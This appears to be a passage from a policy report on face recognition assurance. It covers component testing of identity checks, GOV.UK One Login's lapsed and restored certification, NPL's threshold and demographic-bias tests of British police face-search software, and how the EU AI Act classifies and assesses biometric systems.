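Even if the software failed to extract 1% of faces from selfies and another 1% from documents, the rate would stay near 97%, far above the 46% of the median combination in RIVTD. However, the 97% figure combines the best results from three separate tests, and people at home would do worse than people in a laboratory. The RIVR results suggest that vendors can now build a convenient check from existing components. It is still difficult to build one that is both convenient and able to recognise a forged document.

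### Using component results to choose a service

A bad component result is a reliable warning about the whole service. If a document check refuses 20% of genuine licences, no service built on it can get more than 80% of people through on the first attempt. A good result is much less useful to a buyer because it sets only an upper limit on how well the whole service can do. Fatima and colleagues found a gap between component and service performance even among products with matchers that NIST had evaluated, and Howard and colleagues found that a single component could go from excellent to unusable in dimmer light.

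A more useful requirement would cover the whole service, for example by requiring that at least 90% of genuine applicants finish on their first attempt, using their own phones and documents. An assessor could check this with a trial like GSA's, which would need far fewer people than a false match test. With 1,000 volunteers, the margin of error on a 90% success rate is about two percentage points. The provider would also have to show how many forgeries, masks and injected videos got through in the same configuration.

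Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reported in September that DHS would add deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents to its next rounds of tests. DHS invited separate applications for document checks, selfie matching and attack detection, so vendors will again learn mainly how well their own component works. Agencies that buy a complete service will still need to test it with the people who have to use it.

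## How GOV.UK One Login lost and regained its certificate

Britain certifies complete identity services as well as their components, and a service can lose its certificate because a component has lost one. GOV.UK One Login, the government's own service, lost its certificate this way in April 2025, after the company behind its face check let a certificate lapse. One Login kept running and returned to the official register in January 2026.

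### The lapse

The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs One Login, which lets people use one account for many public services. GDS obtained a certificate under the government's trust framework in December 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk One Login loses certification for digital identity trust framework*. Kantara carried out the assessment, according to Identity Week's *One Login scheme no longer in the official register*.

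iProov supplies the face check. DSIT's *GOV.UK One Login*, an official record of the algorithm, explains that besides matching faces, the software projects patterns of light onto the user's face to check that a live person is there. The app handles about 100,000 identity checks a month, or 70% of One Login's total.

iProov told Computer Weekly that it regularly reviews its certifications against customers' requirements and had allowed this one to lapse after "a standard review". This leaves a puzzle, because at least one large customer evidently needed it. A government spokesperson said only that providers have to recertify as the framework changes, and come off the list if they don't. In October 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, gave a fuller answer in the House of Lords, which the website Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces. She blamed "a supply chain issue" and said that One Login's product,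 approach and security had not changed.

Nothing reported since contradicts her about the face check. iProov's FIDO certificate, which rests on laboratory tests of the same product, stayed valid throughout.

### What users could still do

People could still sign in and prove their identity. Those who couldn't or didn't want to use the face check could answer security questions online or go to a Post Office, as they can today. Companies House, which registers British companies, had started using One Login in March 2025 and was due to make identity checks compulsory on 18 November. Baroness Lloyd said One Login didn't need a certificate for this. Computer Weekly had reported that certification was mandatory for identity systems linked to public services, but the government did not treat it as mandatory.

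Losing the certificate would probably have hurt a private company more. A company needs one to offer digital checks of a person's right to work or rent, so it could have lost that business during a lapse. One Login, by contrast, grew from about six million users in spring 2025 to 13 million by January 2026.

Kantara recertified several iProov products on 16 October 2025, according to Biometric Update's *GOV.UK One Login regains DIATF certification by Kantara but role questions linger*. The official log, OfDIA's *Updates* (2026), shows that iProov joined the register on 9 January 2026 and One Login on 19 January. GDS had to renew One Login's new certificate by its expiry date, 30 October 2026, to keep the service on the register.

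### Who checks whom

OfDIA, which writes the trust framework for providers, belongs to DSIT, the department that runs One Login. OfDIA also writes a separate certification scheme for assessors. UKAS decides whether that scheme is fit for purpose and accredits conformity assessment bodies, such as Kantara, to apply it. OfDIA's *What are valid certificates* (2025) stresses that these bodies alone decide whether to certify. OfDIA then checks that the certificate is complete, and the provider can apply to join the register.

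The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave this arrangement a legal basis. OfDIA's *DVS measures in the Data Act have come into force* (2025) dates the change to 1 December 2025, when a statutory register replaced the earlier, informal one. Certification remains optional, but a provider needs a certificate from an accredited body to be on the register. OfDIA removes a service from the register if its certificate expires or the assessor suspends or revokes it.

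Kantara issued One Login's first certificate under a pilot, a month before UKAS recognised the scheme and eleven months before UKAS accredited Kantara to apply it. The pilot's rules allowed this, but the oversight of certifiers that usually makes a certificate credible was not yet complete.

### What the rules require of a face check

The rules set no maximum error rates. A provider must show in a test report that it has considered whether its rates of false matches, false non-matches, missed attacks and false alarms are appropriate for its needs. It must also have considered whether performance is consistent across demographic groups. These requirements follow the most recent wording, in DSIT's *UK digital verification services trust framework (1.0) pre-release* (2026). That version came out after One Login regained its certificate, so Kantara applied earlier versions that may differ in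 detail.

More detail appears in DSIT's *How to check someone's identity (1.0) pre-release* (2026), also called Good Practice Guide 45. It scores each part of an identity check and combines the scores into an overall level of confidence: low, medium, high or very high. These are its requirements for matching a face by software:

| | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | appropriate for the provider's needs | also based on industry best practice | same as score 3 |
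| Testing | by the provider or an accredited laboratory | by an accredited laboratory | same as score 3 |
| Algorithm | no benchmark required | proven against a recognised benchmark, such as NIST's | same as score 3 |
| Fakes it must detect | simple ones, such as a photo held up to the camera | ones that took time, money and effort | sophisticated ones, such as an animated 3D avatar |
| Taking the selfie | no special conditions | conditions that don't reduce accuracy | supervised by trained staff |

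One Login's certificate covers two medium-confidence profiles, both of which require a score of only 2. At that score, the provider may do its own testing. It could even skip the automated face check, because having a trained person compare the photo, or asking security questions whose answers change over time, earns the same score. So a customer can't tell from "medium" on the register how often the service accepts the wrong face.

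The international standards that the guide refers to don't supply the missing limits. ISO/IEC 19795 describes how to measure matching errors, not how many are acceptable. For attack detection, the guide cites part 1 of ISO/IEC 30107, which sets out concepts. The testing method is in part 3, which ETSI's standard uses.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an impostor could do, which is a reason to leave out the numbers. OfDIA also thinks that meeting a technical standard is not enough. Its *Digital verification at scale* (2026) argues that digital identities are only as strong as the services, processes and organisations around them, which is why OfDIA chose to certify whole services. This is sensible, and the American field tests support it, but OfDIA could assess the whole service and still set numerical limits, as NIST does. Without them, one assessor may accept a false match rate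 of 1 in 1,000 and another insist on 1 in 10,000 for much the same service.

The framework is stricter about disclosure. Providers must explain to users and customers how well their face check performs and how they tested it. Test reports must also fit the actual use. For example, tests of a door-entry system don't count as evidence for a phone app.

DSIT's record for One Login omits the service's actual error rates, although GDS reviews them every quarter. It quotes iProov's laboratory results instead, including a false reject rate of 0.14%. At 100,000 checks a month, that rate would mean about 140 genuine users refused, compared with 10,500 at the 10.5% rate of the best product in GSA's field study. The record also omits the face software's version number, and its only statement on training data is that "it is assumed they use multiple facial data sets".

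The record also cites the FIDO certificate as evidence that the check works for diverse groups, although that certificate doesn't require a test of demographic differences. Other British providers may have a similar weakness. *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* (McConvey, 2026) says an OfDIA report found gaps among British providers in demographic testing and in alternatives to biometrics.

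### The complaint about accreditation

In September 2025, while One Login was off the register, another certification body, the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), declared that the framework "is not fit for accreditation". Biometric Update's *UK digital identity system needs accreditation overhaul, review formally requested* reports that ACCS asked European Accreditation, which oversees national accreditation bodies, to review UKAS's decision to accept the scheme. ACCS objected less to the framework than to the rules for assessors, which it called "badly written" and inconsistent, with whole sections missing. It also objected that DSIT had not published these rules or consulted the public on them.

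ACCS made five specific criticisms:

- Good Practice Guide 45 and its companion on logging in are ambiguous and not binding, so no assessor can apply them in the way accreditation requires.
- Assessors have to include clients' confidential data in their audit documents.
- The scheme bases audits on the size of the provider, whereas product certification normally goes by the complexity of the product.
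- The register shows the highest score a service can achieve, which may not be the score its customers actually get.
- DSIT has a conflict of interest, because it governs the scheme and also runs One Login.

The first criticism is largely right about face checks. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether an error rate is "appropriate", and nothing in the guide would resolve the disagreement. But "technically impossible" is too strong, because assessors in many fields apply requirements that call for judgement. The point about audits also matters for face checks, because a small company can sell a very complex matcher to a service with millions of users.

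To illustrate the fourth criticism, suppose a service reaches score 3 when a customer takes a selfie under good conditions, but score 2 when she answers security questions. If the register lists score 3 and nine in ten customers answer questions, the listing is accurate but misleading. A bank that relies on the service can avoid the problem by asking for the score of each check.

DSIT has a conflict of interest because it keeps the register on which it now appears as a provider. Identity Week reports that many private providers already thought One Login should stay within government rather than compete with them. The lapse is modest evidence against favouritism, since the government's flagship service spent nine months off the register. But DSIT had little discretion over a missing certificate. A disputed judgement about One Login's error rates would be a harder test, but the public would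 be unlikely to hear about one.

Neither UKAS nor the government appears to have answered the five criticisms in public. The closest thing to a reply came in November 2025, when UKAS accredited Kantara. According to OfDIA's *Building trust through independent, accredited conformity assessment* (2025), the decision reflected a finding that the scheme's development was consistent with international standards. This finding contradicts ACCS's conclusion but does not address its arguments.

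The government has since met some of the objections in practice. DSIT's *Certification scheme for the UK digital identity and attributes trust framework* has linked to the scheme's documents since January 2026. Version 1.0 of the framework requires identity providers to use a specified edition of Good Practice Guide 45, with numbered paragraphs that an assessor can cite, but the word "appropriate" is still there. European Accreditation doesn't seem to have published a decision, and UKAS's accreditation of Kantara stands. In September 2026 Kantara was the only body accredited for version 1.0, as Burt (2026) reported in *Kantara first accredited to certify UK digital ID providers to framework v1.0*.

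### Security problems outside the certificate

One Login had security problems unrelated to iProov's paperwork. The Cabinet Office warned GDS about the system in November 2022, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did so in September 2023. Computer Weekly reports that they warned of "serious data protection failings" and "significant shortcomings" in information security. GDS replied that the concerns were outdated and that it had worked to address all of them.

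The NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework lists 39 outcomes that an important public system should achieve. Biometric Update's *One Login 18 steps short of complying with UK national cybersecurity framework* reports that One Login achieved 21 of them in 2025, up from five in 2024. The service therefore probably achieved no more than 21 when Kantara first certified it in December 2024. A system fails an outcome if it lacks any one of several indicators, so some of the 18 failures may have been narrow. It is more worrying that, of five risks GDS had rated "extremely high" in 2023, one still had that rating in 2025 and another was still high.

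This doesn't mean that Kantara made a mistake. Version 1.0 of the trust framework requires a provider to have a system for managing information security, along the lines of ISO/IEC 27001, but mentions the NCSC's 39 outcomes only as guidance a provider "could follow". A separate government standard makes them compulsory for critical public systems. One Login could therefore meet the requirements for its certificate and still fall well short of that standard. The difference matters to users because an attacker who breaks into the systems behind One Login doesn't need to fool the face check.

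GDS spent money on security while the certificate was suspended. Biometric Update's *UK startups accreditation, £18M One Login contracts to build digital ID trust* reports two contracts, £10 million for cybersecurity and £8 million for technical architecture, and describes them as help towards regaining the certificate. This seems to conflict with the minister's statement that security had played no part in the loss, but tougher rules introduced in the meantime may explain it. DSIT says it designed version 0.4 of the framework to raise minimum standards significantly. All version 0.3 certificates expired on 31 March 2026, and One Login's new one ran until October, so Kantara must have assessed it against version 0.4. The regained certificate probably covers more than the lost one did, though two-year contracts of this size will also have served other purposes.

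### Relying on a supplier's certificate

One Login's certificate may seem to have tracked only paperwork, because the service used the same face check before and after the lapse. Anyone who took the removal as a warning about the face check would have been misled.

There is a good argument for the dependence, however. GDS buys its face check from a company that keeps its training data secret, so neither GDS nor its assessor can easily examine how the network works. They need someone to assess the supplier and keep reassessing it as the software changes. Once iProov's certificate lapsed, nobody was doing this under the framework. It would have been wrong for One Login to keep displaying a certificate that relied on such assessment, even if the face check was as good as ever. An automatic rule also means officials don't have to decide whether to make an exception for their own service.

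Version 1.0 says that using certified components may make it easier to show how each part of a service meets the guidance, but it doesn't require services to buy them. GDS could presumably have asked Kantara to examine the face check directly, though the assessment would have taken longer.

The drawback is that each extra supplier adds a way to lose the certificate. Suppose a service relies on four certified suppliers, and each has a 2% chance of missing a renewal in a given year. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one is

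1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.078

or about 8%. If assessors also remove 1% of such services each year because of a serious fault, only about one removal in nine reflects a fault. Customers would soon learn to ignore removals, including the ones that matter. OfDIA could largely prevent this by publishing the reason for each removal. In One Login's case, the minister's explanation came six months after the event, and only because a member of the House of Lords asked.

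The opposite error is more dangerous. If a supplier retrains its network and the new version refuses more older people, every certificate in the chain stays valid unless somebody reports the change. Version 1.0 requires providers to tell OfDIA and their assessor about "material changes" to their technology within 48 hours. The provider has to decide which changes are material, as with FIDO's rule on "significant" updates. Relying on a supplier's certificate also gives no assurance beyond what that certificate covers, and the framework sets no error limit for suppliers.

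DSIT has kept this dependence and told providers to plan for it. It says that certifying components separately has highlighted how much services rely on one another's certificates, though it doesn't mention One Login. Under version 1.0, a provider must include the loss of a supplier's certificate in its risk management and address it in its contracts. Suppliers must plan for how their own lapses would affect the services they supply. OfDIA's *You should plan to renew your certification sooner than you think* (2025) explains that a service recertified 60 days ahead keeps those 60 days, so suppliers lose little by renewing early. None of this would have forced iProov to renew, but GDS could have written such a duty into its contract. iProov has since won a new One Login contract worth up to £45 million, according to Telecompaper's *iProov wins GBP 45 mln ID verification contract for One Login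 service*.

A similar lapse would do more damage now, because other rules increasingly depend on the register. Government guidance from February 2026 makes registered services the preferred way to check customers' identities under the money-laundering regulations. In July OfDIA described plans to let people prove their age with a digital identity when buying alcohol, but only if the services involved are registered. Under those plans, a supplier's missed renewal could leave customers unable to use their phones as proof of age, even though the face check itself had not changed.

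## Police face searches in Britain and the choice of threshold

One Login lost its certificate while its face check stayed the same. In the autumn of 2024, police twice changed the threshold of the face-search software in Britain's Police National Database (PND) without changing the software itself. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, show how much such a change affects the software's errors.

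### Searching a list instead of checking one claim

A woman who opens a bank account claims to be a particular person, so the software compares her selfie with one portrait. Police usually start with a picture of somebody they can't name, such as a still from a shop's camera. The software compares this picture, called the probe, with every image in a database and returns the most similar ones as candidates. The correct answer may be that the person isn't in the database.

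A false match also harms different people in the two settings. At a bank it lets an impostor in, while in a police search it wrongly identifies somebody in the database who may have been nowhere near the crime.

Each extra image in the database is another chance of a false match. If a single comparison has a chance p of producing one, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N images is

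1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1 in 10,000, the most that NIST allows for a face check, the chance grows quickly:

| Images searched | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

The PND holds about 19 million custody images, taken when police detained people, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A matcher that just met NIST's limit would return about 1,900 false matches per search. To keep false matches to 1% of searches, p would have to be about 1 in 1.9 billion. Police therefore need either a much stricter threshold than a bank does or a person to sort through the candidates.

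### Live cameras in London and Cardiff

NPL first tested NeoFace, NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results. In live use, cameras scan passers-by and the system alerts officers when a face matches one on a watchlist. In summer 2022, 405 volunteers walked past police cameras during five operations. NPL later used the software to compare the footage with the volunteers' own photographs and about 178,000 custody images, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men.

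The hit rate is the share of passes by volunteers on the list in which the software recognised them. The false positive rate is the share of passes by volunteers not on the list in which it matched them to somebody else. NPL measured each rate on about 4,000 passes.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positive rate | Falsely matched: Asian / Black / white | Falsely matched: women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
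| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 / 4 / 0 | 2 / 4 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 / 11 / 0 | 7 / 8 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 / 22 / 3 | 16 / 17 |

The last two columns give numbers of people. Real watchlists are much shorter, so Mansfield scaled the false positive rates down in proportion. On one test day, about 35,000 people passed the cameras in Oxford Street. With a watchlist of 10,000, the scaled rates imply about five false alerts that day at a threshold of 0.60, and 23 at 0.56. A watchlist of 1,000 would produce about a tenth as many.

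The scaling assumes that false matches are spread evenly, which is only roughly true. When NPL searched the same custody images with still photographs, one volunteer scored above 0.60 against five different people, and Mansfield could not find out why.

Mansfield concluded that the software treats ethnic groups and the sexes equitably at thresholds of 0.60 and above, because the differences there were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that false matches are equitable. None of the six people falsely matched at 0.60 was white, although 42% of the volunteers were. If all volunteers had been equally likely to be falsely matched, the chance of this would have been about 4%. Six people are too few to settle the question, but at 0.56 Black volunteers were clearly overrepresented among the people falsely matched.

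Mansfield gives hit rates by group only for a threshold of 0.60, with slightly different camera settings. The rates ranged from 83% for Black women to 91% for Asian women, a gap that could be due to chance.

The study recommends a threshold of 0.60 or above "where operationally possible", which leaves the decision to the police.

### The test of the Police National Database

The PND uses different software, made by Cognitec. Police run it after a crime, on pictures from places such as security cameras, doorbells and social media. NPL tested version 5.5, the one in use. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that this version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec had since reached version 5.9.

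The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. NPL reused pictures of 401 volunteers from the earlier study and ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people who were not. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.91% of searches for people in the database. But it then also returns candidates for people who aren't in the database, and all of those candidates are wrong.

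These are the false positive rates at five thresholds. Cognitec's scores are on a different scale from NEC's, so the thresholds are not comparable with those in the live test.

| Group | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
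| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. The exact ratio is unreliable because the 0.1% rate for white women corresponds to roughly one false positive. However, it is well established that the rate for Black women differed from the rates for white women and Black men.

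A strict threshold doesn't make the software equally accurate for everyone, because the hit rates then diverge:

| Group | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 95.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
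| White women | 92.1% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| White men | 90.5% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software wrongly matched nobody, but it missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. Someone who checked only false positives would have concluded that this threshold treated all groups equally.

The effect on the public also depends on whose pictures police search for. NPL recalculated the results at 0.70 as if the probes matched the ethnicity and sex of people arrested. Black women made up 1% of those arrests but 9% of the wrong people ranked first, while white men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of the wrong people ranked first. These shares would be different in practice because the calculation still used a database with equal numbers from each group, unlike the PND.

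Two other features of the test make the PND look better than it probably is. The volunteers' pictures were sharp and large, with open eyes, while security camera images are often blurred and taken from above. The PND also holds about 100 times as many images as the test database. Applying the formula to the test's overall false positive rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 gives a rate of 94% for 19 million images. The 2.7% is certainly not an estimate for the PND, but 94% is probably too high, because some faces are far more prone to false matches than others.

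### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias NPL had found in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

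According to the documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At the current 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. The documents state that the change greatly reduced the bias, but that forces found that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

These two percentages come from papers that the journalists saw, and neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would tell them which threshold is in use. The Home Office's summary does report, however, that the software found the right person in over 99% of the test searches at the police setting. In NPL's results the hit rate was 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police setting is probably about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80 or lower, the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The "limited set of circumstances" in which the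 Home Office says the bias occurs therefore seems to include everyday police use.

It is harder to say how much police lost in 2024. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the hit rate by only about seven percentage points, but three quarters of the police searches that used to return candidates no longer did. Most of the lost candidates may have been the wrong people. Or genuine matches may score much lower when the picture comes from a security camera, in which case police lost real suspects. NPL didn't test such pictures, so its results don't show which explanation is right. Police could find out by recording which candidates they confirmed through further enquiries.

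The forces' complaint was reasonable in principle, because missing a correct match can leave a serious crime unsolved, while a wrong candidate may take up only a few minutes of a trained operator's time. A low threshold is defensible if the people who review the candidates reliably reject the wrong ones.

### How well human review works

Police and the Home Office defend the system by pointing to this human review. A specially trained operator looks at the candidates, and an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms. Officers must look for other evidence before they act. The Home Office stresses that the software makes no decisions and that these safeguards existed before NPL's test.

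The summary gives no error rate for the reviewers, and NPL left human review out of its evaluation. Reviewing is difficult because the software picks the most similar faces out of 19 million, so even the wrong candidates tend to look like the suspect. Suppose 4,000 searches a month return only wrong people, and operators mistakenly confirm a match in 2% of them. Investigators would then be given 80 innocent people a month as possible suspects. The second check would rule out some of them, but the officer sees the same two similar faces and knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match.

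The best recent evidence is a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, which examined these searches at the Home Office's request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the report. Inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that a match is only intelligence and needs further enquiries. Some made too few enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found users submitting pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

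This shows that the safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches by November 2025. That is somewhat reassuring, but CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the inspectors also found that police don't always log their searches. An innocent person whom officers question and release may never learn that a face search led to the questioning.

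Reviewers also have more work to do. In 2025 the same inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectors' count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If the 74% is the same measure as the earlier 56%, reviewers now see possible matches in a larger share of searches than before the threshold was first raised.

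### Regulators and the new software

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO later audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was worse for database searches than for live cameras.

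Police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought new software, which it planned to try out in early 2026. The Home Office reports that police can use the new software "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it has no statistically significant bias, without mentioning settings. The settings matter because NPL also found no significant variation in false positives for the old software at a threshold of 0.85. Police gave up that fairer setting because it produced too few leads, and they could do the same with the new software.

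In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of face recognition, which the EU already regulates through its AI Act. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

### What a certificate would have to fix

NPL tested the PND software but did not certify it, and its report is more informative than most certificates because it gives the errors at five thresholds. A certificate that specified no threshold could truthfully list a hit rate of 99.8% (measured at a threshold of 0.70) and a false positive rate of zero (measured at 0.90), even though no setting achieves both. The customer would still have to choose between finding more suspects and wrongly flagging fewer people, and could change that choice at any time without invalidating the certificate.

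A useful certificate for a search system would state the threshold, the size of the database and the kind of pictures used in testing. It should also limit how much the database can grow, because doubling its size at the same threshold could produce up to twice as many false matches.

A single fixed threshold may be too rigid, since NPL notes that police may need to adjust it for pictures of different quality. The certificate could instead allow a range of thresholds, with tested error rates for each group at both ends, and require a new assessment before anyone sets a threshold outside that range. An auditor could check compliance from the system's settings log in a few minutes. Under this rule, police could still have argued in October 2024 that they needed the lower threshold, but they would have had to make that case to an assessor or regulator before changing it.

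## Biometric systems under the European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. From 2 December 2027, it will require a conformity assessment before anyone can sell a new face search system, like the one British police use, in the EU. FIDO certification, by contrast, is optional for vendors of face checks. The Act requires face search systems to be accurate but doesn't say how accurate, and the European standards that should supply this detail are late.

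### Which biometric systems are high-risk

The Act requires conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists three kinds of biometric system:

- remote biometric identification, which compares people with a database to find out who they are, typically from a distance and without their active involvement
- categorisation of people by sensitive or protected characteristics
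- emotion recognition

The Act bans some uses of these systems. For example, employers generally can't use emotion recognition on their staff, and police can use live face recognition in public places only in limited circumstances.

Annex III exempts systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The selfie check for a new bank account therefore falls outside the high-risk biometric rules, as do most face checks at login. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and reflects this exemption. It lists the types of system that outside assessors can apply to cover, with a code for each of the three kinds of biometric system but none for verification.

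The Act's recitals justify the exemption on the grounds that verification probably affects people's rights less than systems that can scan large numbers of people without their involvement. This is right about surveillance. But some people have to pass these checks to claim benefits, so the argument is less convincing about wrongful refusals, which were common in GSA's field study. The amended Act allows vendors of exempt systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but explicitly does not require them to look.

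The words "sole purpose" leave some cases unclear. A bank might also search each new selfie against a list of known fraudsters, which goes beyond confirming the customer's claimed identity. The search would probably still fall outside the high-risk rules, because the customer takes the selfie herself and is therefore actively involved.

Vendors of search systems might also invoke the Act's exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare an assessment and don't materially influence the decision. A vendor could argue that its software only suggests candidates to a human operator, much as the Home Office defends the police database. This argument should usually fail, because the operator sees only the faces that the software has selected.

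### Who carries out the assessment

Biometrics is the only category in Annex III for which the Act can require an outside assessor. This assessor is a notified body, a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated for work under an EU law. Vendors of high-risk systems for hiring or marking exams do their own assessments.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the two routes for biometric systems. A vendor can use internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards written to support a particular law. Under internal control, the vendor checks its own quality management and technical documentation and declares that the system complies. If the standards don't exist, or the vendor has applied only some of them, a notified body must assess the quality management and the documentation.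 The notified body can also examine the training data and demand further tests or run its own.

| System | Who assesses it under the Act |
|---|---|
| Face check at login or account opening | nobody |
| Face search at a stadium, standards applied in full | the vendor or a notified body, as the vendor chooses |
| Face search at a stadium, standards missing or partly applied | a notified body |
| Face search for police, standards missing or partly applied | the market surveillance authority |

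The last row reflects a special rule in Article 43, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority, which for these uses is normally the national data protection authority, takes the place of the notified body. This avoids having a private assessor paid by the vendor judge police software, but a data protection office may need to hire a laboratory to test a matcher properly. The rule applies only when the system needs an outside assessment, so a vendor that has fully applied the standards can still assess its own police system.

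Every new high-risk biometric system needs an outside assessor until the standards are complete. After that, a vendor can do without one, so completing the standards will reduce outside scrutiny. How much this matters depends on how demanding the standards are.

### Accuracy without an error rate

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Vendors must state the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Where relevant, they must also protect the system against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. A vendor can show compliance with the cybersecurity requirement by meeting the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products.

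The article sets no maximum error rate and no minimum size of change that a system must withstand. A guaranteed radius like the one Paik and colleagues proved would be useful evidence of robustness, but an assessor would have no official figure to compare it with.

Very different products could also count as "appropriate". In NPL's test of the police database software, the strictest threshold missed many Black men, while looser thresholds returned more wrong candidates, especially for Black women. A vendor could call either kind of setting appropriate, and Article 15 would not settle whether the vendor was right.

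The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote identification system before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. An engineer could write most of this rule as a formal specification and prove that the software blocks any action until two different users have confirmed the match, but the proof wouldn't show that either user had checked it carefully.

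### The missing standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the harmonised standards. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) says the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and the next one. The briefing gives the second deadline as August 2025, but the Council of the EU gives August 2026, which seems more likely because August 2025 was only two months after the revised request.

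Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, reports 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The published total overstates progress, because three of the five published titles the website highlights are technical reports, which provide background and set no requirements, and a fourth covers the competence of professional AI ethicists.

The fifth, EN 18286, is the only published standard written to support the Act's high-risk requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, gives 14 October as the date it enters into force. It specifies how providers of AI systems in any sector should manage quality. A vendor with an inaccurate matcher could still meet it, as with ISO/IEC 42001.

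The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each published standard against the Act and, if the standard passes, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. Once listed, the standard has legal effect, and authorities must presume that a system which follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

No standard for the Act yet specifies a property that a verifier could prove about a face network. The standards on accuracy and robustness are still in development. Because they have to serve systems as different as face search and credit scoring, they will probably cover how to choose, measure and report metrics but let vendors set the limits. An existing international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but somebody still has to decide which property to prove and how large a change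 the network should withstand.

If the European standards do not set limits, a vendor could choose its own maximum false positive rate, measure its own system against it, and sign its own declaration of conformity. ETSI also lets providers of identity checks set their own goals, but it requires an accredited laboratory to test their attack detection.

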